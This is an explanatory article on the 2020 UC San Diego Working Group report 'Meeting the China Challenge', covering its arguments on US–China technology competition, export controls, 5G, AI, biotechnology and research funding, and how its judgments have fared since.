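# "Meeting the China Challenge": the 2020 UC San Diego report on US–China technology competition

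## Who wrote the report, what it argued and how it was received

*Meeting the China Challenge: A New American Strategy for Technology Competition* is a policy report on how the United States should compete with China in science and technology. The Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations, a 28-member panel, published it on 16 November 2020, thirteen days after the presidential election, as a guide for the next president's transition team. The Working Group disagreed with the many politicians in Washington who then believed that the United States was losing a technology race and should cut its ties with China. It wanted the government to spend more on research at home and to guard a few sensitive points closely, while leaving most scientific and commercial exchange with China open.

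### Origin and members

The 21st Century China Center, a research institute at the University of California San Diego, organized the project. Its chair, Susan Shirk, also led the wider Task Force on U.S.-China Policy together with Orville Schell of the Asia Society in New York, and the Working Group operated under that task force. Peter Cowhey, then dean of the university's School of Global Policy and Strategy, chaired the Working Group. He knew telecommunications from the inside: as the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, noted, he had run the international bureau of the Federal Communications Commission in the 1990s. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the study. (The 21st Century China Center gives the number of members as 29 on its own web page, but lists 28.)

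Thirteen of the 28 members held university posts. The rest came mostly from think tanks and business, including the software company Salesforce and Silicon Valley Bank. Several had served in government, including Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Karl Eikenberry, a retired general and former ambassador to Afghanistan. The Working Group called itself bipartisan, and in the university's advance notice, *Report to Unveil New American Strategy for U.S.-China Science and Technology Competition*, Clark described the report's intended reader as the transition team of either party. But the membership leaned towards universities, which depend heavily on foreign students and co-authors and stood to lose a good deal from the restrictions under debate.

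The Working Group met in person three times between September 2019 and March 2020, in San Diego, Washington and San Mateo. When the pandemic came, it moved online and split into four small groups, each of which drafted a case study. A few outside readers commented on the drafts, and the Working Group stated that these readers were not responsible for the result. Cowhey also wanted to educate his own profession. He wrote that foreign-policy specialists had once taught themselves the logic of nuclear deterrence, and that those who worked on China now needed to do the same with science and technology.

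### The powers in dispute

Much of the debate that the Working Group entered was about how far the government should use legal powers it already had, such as export controls. An export control prohibits sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, either entirely or without a government licence. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. Because the rules cover know-how, an American company can need a licence to share controlled technical information with a foreign employee, even in its own offices.

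The Commerce Department applies this power to specific customers through the Entity List, a list of organizations to which nobody may sell controlled items without a licence. The department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, in 2019. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it.

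Decoupling is a much broader policy that would cut most scientific, commercial and technological ties between the two countries. In ChinaFile's *How Can the U.S. Maintain Global Leadership in Science and Technology?*, one member of the Working Group described it as dismantling the technology and production chains that cross the border. A government could decouple by using its existing powers widely enough. The Working Group opposed decoupling but not the powers themselves. For example, it wanted more suppliers of surveillance equipment for Xinjiang added to the Entity List and stricter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

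### The argument

The Working Group saw three problems: the United States had let the foundations of its technological strength erode, China had become a formidable competitor, and Washington had overreacted to China in ways that would further damage American innovation.

The members were hard on China all the same. They picked out five features of the challenge:

- The Chinese state finances and directs technology as a route to regional dominance and global power.
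- China sometimes acquires foreign technology illegally, by hacking and espionage.
- It is making a large effort to set the world's future technical standards.
- It has worn away the line between commerce and national security, and its law obliges every citizen and company to assist the security agencies.
- It pursues "military-civil fusion", a strategy under Xi Jinping's personal direction for putting civilian technology to military use.

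From this the Working Group derived three goals. The first was to strengthen American innovation, above all with more federal money for research. The second was targeted risk management, with tight controls at a few weak points and monitoring, safeguards and backups everywhere else. This approach was modeled on cybersecurity, where defenders watch for intruders, use several layers of protection and keep spare capacity so that they can recover. They do not expect to seal networks off at the national border or eliminate risk. The third goal was to preserve as much as possible of the open exchange of people, knowledge and goods.

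The Working Group insisted that each goal depends on the other two. The United States can stay open only if it gets better at handling the theft and leakage that openness brings. It can do that only with a strong, properly funded innovation system of its own, which is easier to build with the foreign talent and ideas that openness provides. By the Working Group's logic, a government that adopted the controls without funding the research would weaken its ability to manage the risks.

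The report then makes sixteen joint recommendations, five under the first goal, seven under the second and four under the third. Some are concrete, such as raising federal research and development (R&D) to 1% of GDP. Others are more like guidelines for making policy, such as "small yard, high fence" (restrict few technologies, but guard those strictly) or the advice to define a problem before choosing a tool for it. The Working Group illustrated that advice with human rights, arguing that denying China advanced AI would do little for the people under surveillance in Xinjiang because the police there get by with ordinary technology.

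The four case studies cover fundamental research, 5G mobile networks, AI and biotechnology. The members thought that the benefits of working with China vastly outweighed the risks to national security in fundamental research and biotechnology. They saw larger risks in AI and 5G and asked for new safeguards there, but still not for separation.

### The claim of an American lead

"Meeting the China Challenge" bases its argument on the judgment that the United States was ahead in all four fields and in better shape than the pessimists believed. If that was right, and if openness was a large part of the reason, then closing up would lose the advantage it was meant to protect.

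The Working Group meant different things by a lead in different fields. In fundamental research, the lead rested on American universities and their ability to attract foreign talent. In AI, the group found the United States ahead "by most measures", with facial recognition as the one clear exception. In biotechnology, it found that Americans had dominated the industry since the 1970s, but said China might catch up or even pass them in some areas. The 5G claim was the boldest, since Huawei was already the largest seller of 5G radio equipment. It was partly a forecast, because the American lead was in chips, software and cloud computing, which would drive the next stage of the technology.

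The Working Group called the gap between US and Chinese R&D spending "vanishing" and used it to argue for a larger federal budget. By its figures, China spent $554.3 billion in 2018, or 26.3% of the world total, compared with 27.6% for the United States. Those shares put US spending at about $582 billion.

### Did China have a data advantage?

Many people who expected China to win in AI pointed to its supply of data. China has more than a billion people and weak privacy protection, so they thought its companies could train their systems on far more examples than American companies could. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil.

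The Working Group, whose AI chapter drew heavily on earlier work by its member Helen Toner, had two replies. First, data is unlike oil because one set of data cannot stand in for another. Records of what people buy help to predict what they will buy next, but they don't help to find missiles in satellite photographs. Whether China has an advantage therefore depends on the application, the data it needs and how much of that data China has. For many military purposes, the group thought the United States was ahead because it has more bases and platforms collecting data in more environments. Second, even data of the right kind helps less as more is added. A system trained on 100 million examples may do nearly as well as one trained on 200 million. Some systems need no outside examples. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned entirely by playing against itself and beat predecessors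 that had studied human games.

The second reply was that companies in China would not have the unrestricted access to personal data that outsiders imagined. Chinese consumers had begun to worry about privacy, and their government was writing data-protection rules modeled on Europe's, though somewhat looser.

Cowhey and Shirk (2021) took the case to Wall Street Journal readers that January in *The Danger of Exaggerating China's Technological Prowess*. They also counted two errors in the data argument, but both came from the first reply, that data sets are not interchangeable and that more data brings diminishing returns. They left out the second reply, about Chinese privacy rules, which was the weaker one. The Working Group had itself acknowledged that nothing restrained the Chinese government's access to its citizens' data, and the state had been the chief backer of facial recognition, the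 one area where the group put China ahead.

The first reply's conclusion, that a large population did not by itself give China the lead, has held up better than the argument for it. The argument fits AI systems that learn a single task from a single specialized collection of data, as most did at the time. The large language models that soon came to dominate the field learn from enormous mixed collections of text and can then do many kinds of tasks, which makes data more of a general-purpose resource than the Working Group allowed. But much of that text is public writing, which developers in any country can gather, and the shopping records of Chinese consumers have little to do with it.

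### How the diagnosis looks now

The United States spent slightly more on R&D than China in 2018, but by 2024 China was slightly ahead. According to *Discovery* (2026), a set of indicators from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science, China spent $1.028 trillion in 2024 (29.6% of the world total) and the United States spent $1.009 trillion (29.0%).

Whether China now outspends the United States on research depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. The trillion-dollar totals are adjusted for purchasing power because prices are lower in China. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles the international figures, put China's spending at 102% of the American level using 2024 price ratios, 90–95% using those of 2020, and only about half at market exchange rates. It also cautioned that these price ratios were designed for whole economies, not for research.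 The Working Group's 2018 figures, which put China at 95% of the United States, must have been price-adjusted too, because at exchange rates China had reached only 44% by 2014. On price-adjusted figures, then, China has moved from slightly behind the United States to roughly level. This supports the Working Group's concern about budgets but does not show which country leads in research results.

The American lead in AI has survived but become much smaller. It is usually measured by the Arena score, a chess-style rating based on people's votes between two models' answers. In May 2023, the best American model scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese one below 1,000, according to Stanford University's AI Index (reported in Fortune, 2026). By March 2026 the gap was 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), even though private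 investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A percentage difference in this kind of rating does not mean very much, but the scores can be converted into odds. A 300-point lead means winning about 85 comparisons in 100. A 2.7% lead on a score of around 1,500 is about 40 points, which means winning about 56 in 100.

Other measures are more mixed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. One Chinese model also reached the top of a ranking for coding agents. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) might leave Chinese models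 up to nine months behind. In the same week, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three American companies at the frontier with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. These views are compatible because a small difference in test scores can still amount to many months when models improve quickly, and a country can trail at the very top while having more good developers below it.

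The Working Group was right that the United States led China, and the United States still leads today. But the group was too confident about the margin. It wrote that the United States could draw on strengths that China lacked and was "unlikely to acquire in the near future", mainly meaning foreign talent, open research and allies, but China has closed most of the gap despite them.

Biotechnology has gone more as the members hoped, at least as measured by money and citations. Pharmaceuticals accounted for 17% of American business R&D in 2022 and 4% of China's, according to NCSES. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, found that Chinese companies in advanced industries spent 20% less on R&D than American ones after adjusting for wages. Without software and biopharmaceuticals, they spent 6% more, so those two industries account for the whole American lead. ITIF (2026) also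 counted 521 American companies investing in R&D in these industries, of which 181 were in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, the largest group by a clear margin.

NCSES reported that 1.8% of American papers in biology and biomedicine from 2022 were among the most cited 1% in the world, compared with 1.1% of Chinese papers. But China published about twice as many papers as the United States across all fields that year, so it may still have produced more influential papers despite its lower rate. It is safer to say that the United States leads in biotechnology spending and average research impact than that it leads in everything.

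### Reception

Early coverage focused on Huawei and President-elect Joe Biden. Wu's *Top minds appeal to Joe Biden to reboot US tech policy*, published in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, reported that a "high-powered" group wanted Washington to end its total exclusion of Chinese technology companies. Commentators on the right were less enthusiastic about the proposal, and the columnist David Goldman called it a retreat.

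The Internet Governance Project did not agree with all of the report's analysis or recommendations, but it called the 5G chapter a "refreshing relief from the panic" in Washington and was glad to see the debate turn away from policies driven by fear. The project had long been wary of that panic, so it was already sympathetic to this approach.

The China Strategy Group, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was writing at the same time. It formed in July 2020 and produced a report called "Asymmetric Competition". In the passages quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, Schmidt's group held that "some degree of disentangling is inevitable and preferable" and that trends in both countries pushed towards "some kind of bifurcation". The Working Group, by contrast, had called a split into two hostile camps self-defeating and impracticable.

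The two groups proposed fairly similar tools. Schmidt's group also wanted easier immigration for skilled people and new partnerships abroad, identified a limited set of critical technologies, and regarded bans on Chinese internet platforms as a last resort. The Working Group conceded that radical decoupling might one day become unavoidable. But Schmidt's group started from the assumption that some separation would happen and asked how to manage it, while the Working Group wanted each barrier to be justified separately.

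Allison, whom Cowhey and Shirk had criticized by name, did not change his mind. In December 2021 he and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of the rivalry. The Washington Examiner's *China is winning the tech war* quoted the study's forecast that China "will overtake the U.S. in the next decade" in the foundational technologies of the century.

Several people involved in the report soon joined the Biden administration, where they had the chance to act on its advice. Jason Matheny, who had helped lead the drafting of the case studies, went to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Jose Fernandez, one of the outside readers, became under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. Working Group members Melanie Hart and Jessica Chen Weiss took advisory posts at the State Department. These appointments show a connection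 between the Working Group and the administration but do not prove influence. Matheny and Hart were already running research on technology and on China at Washington institutions, where new administrations tend to look for staff, and they might well have held the same jobs and given the same advice if the Working Group had never met.

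## How to decide which technologies and investments to restrict

The Working Group thought that Washington often picked a tool before it understood the problem, and it wanted officials to judge each restriction separately. It never laid its method out in order, but its recommendations and case studies imply five steps:

1. Define the problem precisely. Theft of know-how, dependence on one supplier and human rights abuses call for different tools.
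2. Ask whether a restriction would solve that problem, given what China can already make or buy elsewhere and where the technology is heading.
3. Restrict only the points of real vulnerability, and guard those strictly.
4. Add safeguards that apply to every country, since criminals and other states can exploit the same weaknesses.
5. Weigh the cost to American innovation, which differs from one technology to the next.

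These steps put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. But they offer no way to compare a gain in security with a loss to research, so two officials could follow them and still disagree. The Working Group wanted more agencies and technical experts involved in such decisions, which would give officials better information but wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### An export rule that backfired

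The Working Group's example of a control that backfired comes from 5G standards, the specifications that let phones, chips and base stations from different makers work together. Companies negotiate these standards in committees, and Huawei was a leading participant. The first Trump administration had restricted exports to Huawei as part of a wider effort to keep its equipment out of 5G networks worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Because export controls cover know-how, an American engineer who explained a technical proposal to a committee with Huawei in the room risked making an illegal export. Huawei's engineers could carry on as before, so a rule meant to weaken the company gave it a freer hand in designing the standards.

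The Working Group overstated the effect of export controls when it wrote that they had "temporarily prevented the United States from participating" in 5G standards work. By its own count, 55 companies were taking part through the American umbrella organization in 2020, and 128 through the Chinese one. It also blamed limited American participation on the cost for small firms and a loss of interest among large ones. The Commerce Department had already exempted standards work with Huawei in June 2020, and it extended the exemption to other companies on the Entity List in September 2022. The mistake in the rule was fixable, but checking whether the rule would solve the problem should have caught it earlier.

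### What the cybersecurity model adds

The Working Group bases its approach on "zero trust" cybersecurity, in which defenders assume that intruders will get past the firewall, the barrier between a company's network and the outside world. The network therefore checks every user and device, and gives each one access only to the parts it needs. Defenders still lock down some systems, such as military software, completely, but doing that everywhere would be expensive and would slow innovation.

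For China, this means assuming that some Chinese equipment will always be somewhere on the route that American data travels, and limiting the damage it could do. The analogy works well for that risk and for supply chains, where a second supplier serves as a backup. It works less well for know-how, because a company can restore its network after an attack but cannot make a competitor forget a manufacturing method. Where a leak would be permanent, preventing it matters more than recovering afterwards, so the case for strict controls is stronger than the cybersecurity analogy would imply.

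### Three criteria for a control

For deciding which know-how deserves that protection, the Working Group turned to one of its members, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2019, she had proposed that a technology should face tighter export controls if it meets three conditions:

- It is essential to military technology. Being useful to an army is not enough, because armies buy a lot of ordinary commercial equipment.
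- Knowledge of it is scarce outside a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries.
- The United States is truly ahead, and nobody develops the technology except in America or in countries with similar export controls.

The third condition matters because foreign customers can otherwise buy the same thing from someone else. Sacks warned that they would also start "designing out" American components, so American suppliers would lose business and China would still get the technology. She declined to name the technologies that would pass her test because she thought nobody could know in advance which would prove crucial. Instead, she wanted military and civilian experts to review the list regularly.

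The Working Group used a shortened version of the criteria as a starting point for choosing which research to classify. It kept the requirement of an American lead but dropped the requirement that other producing countries have similar controls, which would be a serious omission for exports.

The conditions can conflict. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, pointed out in a speech on export controls that some components of third-generation mobile phones were also important parts of radars that can detect stealth aircraft (Gates 2010, *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*). Such a component may be essential to a weapon and still be sold worldwide. By Sacks's test, the government should not restrict it, however dangerous the radar, because the control would not keep it from anyone.

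The newest technology is not always the most dangerous. Kevin Wolf (2018), a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that most extraordinarily advanced technologies pose no threat, while many simple, old ones, such as those unique to standard military equipment, warrant controls on exports to most of the world. Much of this military technology would fail Sacks's test for scarcity or an American lead, but she was writing about emerging technologies, and separate rules already cover weapons.

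### "Small yard, high fence"

The idea of strictly guarding a few things is older than the slogan. In 1995, the National Research Council advised the Department of Energy to "construct high fences around narrow areas" when classifying information, according to the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999).

*Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that the White House promised "to build high walls around a smaller yard" in a fact sheet of 20 April 2010. In his prepared speech that day, Gates spoke of higher walls around "fewer, more critical items" but did not mention a yard. Sacks and Lorand Laskai later credited the phrase "small yard, high fence" to him in an October 2018 essay, which also appeared in Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*.

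In 2010 the aim was to shorten a control list that had grown too long. Gates recalled that when he was tracking illegal technology transfers for the CIA in 1982, the list was so long that his staff wasted time on things "you could buy at Radio Shack". By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications to export to Europe and NATO countries and approving more than 95% of them. Items stayed on the list after they stopped being sensitive because the list was so difficult to change. Gates wanted a tiered system in which items would move to lighter controls as they became less sensitive.

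Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" in October 2022, days after the government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study based on interviews with 33 former officials, concluded that technology was at the center of the strategy and that the administration wanted to compete with China while coexisting with it. That aim is compatible with restricting only a few technologies, but former officials have an incentive to describe their own policy as restrained.

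Critics complained that the list of restricted technologies kept growing. The administration tightened its chip rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, and a government that treats technology as the decisive contest will always find another item that looks important. In an April 2023 speech, Sullivan had defended the controls as limited to a narrow slice of technology and a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily, and denied that they amounted to a blockade.

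Restrictions can grow in two ways. Officials can close loopholes in existing controls, which repairs the fence, or they can restrict a new technology, which enlarges the yard and needs its own justification. Sullivan's reply accounts for the first kind of growth but does little to explain where the second would stop. Removing technologies from the yard would be better evidence that a government means the slogan, and removal was the part of the idea Gates cared about most.

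### Artificial intelligence and surveillance in Xinjiang

The Working Group's first objection to a broad AI embargo was that it would not affect the checkpoints, searches and informers used in the mass surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Sacks added that developers often publish the code for systems such as facial recognition, and that a government can do almost nothing to stop the code from spreading once it is online.

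A broad ban would also restrict technology with legitimate uses. The Working Group gave the example of language-processing software, which can help a censor find forbidden posts but also translates documents and improves search results. Export controls already covered systems built specifically for censorship or surveillance. The group expected broader limits on sharing research to slow American laboratories and push researchers who were able to move towards Canada and Britain, which were recruiting them.

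"Meeting the China Challenge" favored singling out suppliers by name, as the Commerce Department had done in October 2019 when it added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. A listing leaves the technology available to everyone else, so it harms American research much less than an embargo would.

But the argument against the embargo also weakens the case for the listings. If the police can manage with ordinary tools, they can probably also manage when a few named suppliers lose access to American parts. Listings are still worth doing because they can raise those firms' costs and stop American companies from helping them, but they are unlikely to end the surveillance. The Working Group also dismissed the role of AI a little too quickly. It conceded that advanced AI could strengthen repression, and Sacks had cited reports that the authorities were using AI to pick out Uighur faces.

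The group expected AI research to become less open as commercial competition grew. If companies publish less, know-how becomes scarcer and controls on it become more practical, so the same method for deciding what to restrict could lead to a different decision on AI.

### Chinese money in American biotechnology

A foreign venture capital fund with a small stake in a young biotechnology company may see unpublished results or influence what the company works on next. CFIUS, however, had traditionally reviewed only deals that gave a foreign investor control. Members of both parties worried that neither CFIUS nor the export rules could deal with Chinese investment in early-stage companies whose technology was not yet subject to any controls, according to slides by the law firm Akin Gump (2018).

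Congress responded in 2018 with two laws. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let CFIUS review some minority investments in "critical technologies", and a companion law updated export controls. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing described the aim as "highly guarded inward and outward regimes" that would leave room for a productive relationship.

The Working Group supported the investment law and asked CFIUS to improve its monitoring of Chinese venture capital in biotechnology. It wanted CFIUS to separate ordinary commercial investments from a small set of strategic ones, and it wanted investors to disclose who ultimately owned the money.

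In their Majalla essay, Laskai and Sacks had suggested telling the difference by checking the investing company's ownership and governance, along with any large contracts it holds with China's armed forces. They thought state-backed funds among its main shareholders should cause alarm, but that a Communist Party office inside the company should not by itself, because Chinese companies commonly need one to survive. They also feared that the new law was too broad, because by one reading its definition of advanced technology could cover the software Netflix uses to recommend films.

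Young biotechnology companies often run out of money between a promising discovery and a product, and if the government blocks a Chinese investor, they may not find an American one to replace it. The Working Group suggested expanding federal grants for small businesses to cover earlier stages of research. Without similar support, tighter screening could protect a company's secrets but leave it without the money to turn them into a product.

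US policy has since become less selective. In February 2025 President Trump told agencies to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict investment in whole sectors, including technology and health care, by people and companies tied to China. Under that approach, the group's distinction between ordinary and strategic investment matters much less.

The Working Group did not address American investment in China, which can bring a Chinese company expertise and contacts as well as cash. President Biden ordered controls on such investment in August 2023, and the rules took effect in January 2025. They prohibit some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. Congress wrote the controls into law in December 2025 and added hypersonic systems. Neither the rules nor the law covered biotechnology, so both still allowed an American fund to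 invest in a Chinese biotechnology company, even as Washington grew more suspicious of Chinese investment in the United States.

### Huawei and the bet on Open RAN

Sacks's criteria are about what to sell, so they don't help with Huawei, where the United States was deciding what to buy. By the Working Group's figures, Huawei was present in more than 90 networks and had almost 30% of the world market for radio equipment. The group distinguished three dangers: China might use the equipment to spy, shut a network down in a crisis, or use a country's dependence on Huawei to influence that country's other decisions.

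Banning Huawei would solve part of this problem. The group accepted that countries could justify a ban if they saw China as a possible adversary, and seven such countries, including the United States, Australia and India, had already almost entirely excluded Huawei from their core infrastructure. But American calls and data would still cross foreign networks that used its equipment. Huawei also had 21% of the world's fiber-optic networks, including a significant presence in the United States, and a ban on its radios would not affect them.

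For countries that kept Huawei, the group recommended stronger encryption, regular inspection of its software and a rule keeping its equipment away from intelligence, military and nuclear sites. Britain had tried such a rule before banning Huawei. Countries could also require Huawei's base stations to use chips from approved suppliers. These measures would reduce spying more reliably than they would reduce dependence, since a country that inspects Huawei's software still needs Huawei to maintain the network.

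The Working Group's long-term answer to dependence was Open RAN. In a traditional mobile network, an operator buys most of its radio equipment from one company because the parts use proprietary connections that rivals cannot easily match. Open RAN makes those connections standard, so an operator can mix suppliers. A related design moves much of the work from specialized hardware to software on ordinary servers. The Working Group compared this to the 1990s, when the open internet let new companies end the dominance of IBM and AT&T. It expected Open RAN to weaken the four dominant suppliers, Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and create opportunities for American firms. It wanted the government to support Open RAN by funding research, providing test sites and buying the equipment itself.

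David Goldman, writing in Asia Times, thought the group was betting on a "Silicon Valley pet project". He argued that Open RAN was untested, and that replacing dedicated chips with software could take years and might raise costs. Nokia was the only main supplier that had endorsed it. Ericsson and Huawei called it unwieldy and unstable, though they had the most to lose from it.

Goldman's larger complaint was that the group had given up on American leadership in telecoms equipment. He thought that if the United States would not build a national champion, it should install cheap equipment quickly, concentrate on the applications that would run on 5G, and let Huawei compete in the American market under security review. He expected the United States to have 10,000 5G base stations by the end of 2020, compared with 700,000 in China, and feared that if it spent several years experimenting with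 Open RAN, it would lose leadership in applications as well.

Open RAN has proved workable but has not opened the market as the Working Group hoped. Dish built a new American network around it, but in August 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and rely on AT&T's network for much of its service. AT&T had adopted Open RAN itself in December 2023, but it gave the contract, worth up to about $14 billion, to Ericsson, one of the incumbents that the design was supposed to weaken. Huawei was still the world's largest seller of radio equipment in 2025, despite the bans.

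Goldman was therefore right to doubt that Open RAN would soon produce strong American suppliers. His alternative also had a serious weakness. Security reviews might have caught spying, but if the United States had built its networks with Huawei equipment, it would have depended on a Chinese company for spare parts and software updates in any later crisis.

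## How to fund research and keep it open while managing the risks

The Working Group blamed the weaknesses of American science on "American policy errors, not Chinese actions", and it most wanted to correct underfunding. By its figures, federal R&D had fallen to 0.61% of GDP in 2018, the lowest point of a decline that began in the 1960s. It asked for at least 1%, the average since 1976. With GDP at about $20.6 trillion in 2018, that would have meant raising annual spending from roughly $126 billion to at least $206 billion. The extra $80 billion is about nine times the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities.

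### Money promised and money spent

In 2022, Congress passed a version of the Endless Frontier Act, which the Working Group had endorsed, as part of the CHIPS and Science Act. As Widder (2026) recounts in *IMHO*, the new law authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, or about $16 billion a year. But an authorization only sets out what Congress may spend later, and Congress appropriated much less. NSF received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, little more than half the authorized yearly average.

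NSF's research account was the same in 2026 as in 2024, at just under $7.2 billion. Within it, Widder found that a new directorate for turning research into technology gained 46%, while the six older directorates, which fund most of the basic science, lost 16%.

NSF's next budget could be much smaller. President Trump asked for $4 billion for fiscal 2027, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate's draft would raise the budget modestly, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. In early December 2026, Congress had not decided, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

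The Working Group's other spending target, 3% of GDP for public and private R&D together, was much easier to meet. The United States reached about 3.45% in 2024, according to *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. But federal spending stayed well below 1%, and the Working Group had pointed out that companies mostly pay for applied research and product development. Meeting the overall target therefore did little for basic research, which was the Working Group's main worry.

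### AI research and testing

For AI, the Working Group wanted NSF to spend $1.8 billion a year on basic research, about $1 billion more than the agency had requested for 2021. It thought federal money mattered most where companies were likely to invest too little, and it named three areas of AI safety:

- robustness, which means that a system works safely in varied conditions, even when someone is trying to interfere with it
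- assurance, which means that people can understand and control the system
- specification, which means that the system does what its operator intended

The proposal set aside no share for safety, so NSF could have reached $1.8 billion and still spent little on it. NSF never came close to that target, putting its AI funding at $636 million for 2024 and requesting $655 million for 2026. Both figures are just over a third of the target and less than the roughly $800 million implied by the 2021 request. NSF's AI total overlaps with other programs, so small differences between years may reflect bookkeeping, but there was clearly no large increase. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, but using AI to speed up chemistry or physics is a different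 purpose from studying how to make AI safe.

The Working Group also wanted $50 million more for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It said this would double the White House's 2020 request, which implies a total of around $100 million. Five years later, Congress provided roughly half that total. The 2026 budget gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ, including up to $10 million to expand the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

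### What a stay rate can show

The Working Group argued for openness mainly because many Chinese scientists and engineers who train in the United States stay there. Chinese students earned 66,690 American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2017. The group put the stay rate for Chinese graduates at 83% after five years and 90% after ten. If those rates held for all of them, between 55,000 and 60,000 stayed. The group added that international teams write the most cited papers, and that working with Chinese laboratories lets Americans see what those laboratories are doing.

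One footnote in the report puts the share of American doctorates in these fields earned by students from China at almost a third, which is too high. That must be their share of the doctorates earned by foreigners. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts the Chinese share of all science and engineering doctorates at 17% in 2020.

In 2023, the latest year available, 83% of Chinese graduates who had been on temporary visas were living in the United States about five years after their doctorates, and 85% about ten years after, according to NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026). The five-year average for all countries was 73%, with Iran at 97% and South Korea at 50%. Stay rates don't record what graduates work on or whether they pass secrets to anyone, so they don't measure security risk. They also leave out students who never came,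 so they can hold steady even if the number of graduates falls sharply.

The United States still gets some benefit from the scientists it trains when they move abroad. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked American doctoral dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to their authors' later publications and to the patents that cited them. About 25% of the graduates who kept publishing, Americans included, left within 15 years. American patent owners accounted for 70% of the patent citations to research these graduates did before leaving and 50% of the citations to research they did afterward. The share from the country they moved to rose from 2% to 10%. This is good evidence that American industry keeps benefiting from scientists who emigrate. But patents don't capture secret military work, and the sample leaves out graduates who stopped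 publishing, who could include many in industry or weapons research.

### Four risks and their remedies

The Working Group accepted that some collaboration was harmful. It listed four risks, and its recommendations can be matched to them roughly as follows:

- Researchers may pass on confidential information, for example from grant proposals they are reviewing. Universities should train staff and students in research ethics and vet international projects, and the government should prosecute spying.
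- Researchers may hide money from China. Universities should require them to disclose foreign funding and outside commitments, the government should audit the universities, and federal agencies should agree on consistent rules.
- Graduates may take their skills back to China, sometimes through state recruitment programs. The government should make it easier for them to stay, and should aim visa screening at researchers more than at bachelor's and master's students who do no research.
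- Basic research may turn out to have military uses. The government should classify a few sensitive fields and move the work to national laboratories.

The group also wanted the FBI to hire scientists and consult outside experts, so that agents could tell basic research from sensitive technology. In May 2015, agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at gunpoint for allegedly sharing technology secrets with China, but prosecutors dropped the case four months later.

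Disclosure rules are the most practical of these remedies, but they work better against careless or greedy researchers than against spies, who can lie on the form. They also give prosecutors an offense that is much easier to prove than espionage, which makes it tempting to treat bad paperwork as a sign of disloyalty.

### Where basic research ends

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, allows the government to restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute says otherwise. Fundamental research includes basic and applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. The Working Group wanted to keep this rule and classify a few narrow fields, with Sacks's criteria as a starting point. Foreign nationals could not work in those fields.

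But the group also conceded that leaving basic science open while restricting applied technology was "no longer relevant". Discoveries in the life sciences now reach practical use faster, and in AI, basic and applied research are hardly separate. This weakens NSDD-189 less than one might expect, because the directive's test is whether scientists publish the research, not how practical it is.

It is a much bigger problem for the plan to restrict only a narrow area of research. Officials have to choose what to classify before anyone knows which results will matter. If they wait until a military use is obvious, the important papers may already be public. If they act early, they have to close off a large area such as machine learning and lose the foreign researchers who do much of the work in it. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so it offers no way to classify AI research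 that companies pay for themselves.

Restricting individual projects would be easier than restricting whole fields. A new method for training neural networks could stay open, while a project to adapt it for missile guidance moved to a secure laboratory. The Working Group praised universities such as MIT for reviewing risky international projects one at a time, but it gave no rule for deciding when an open project has become sensitive.

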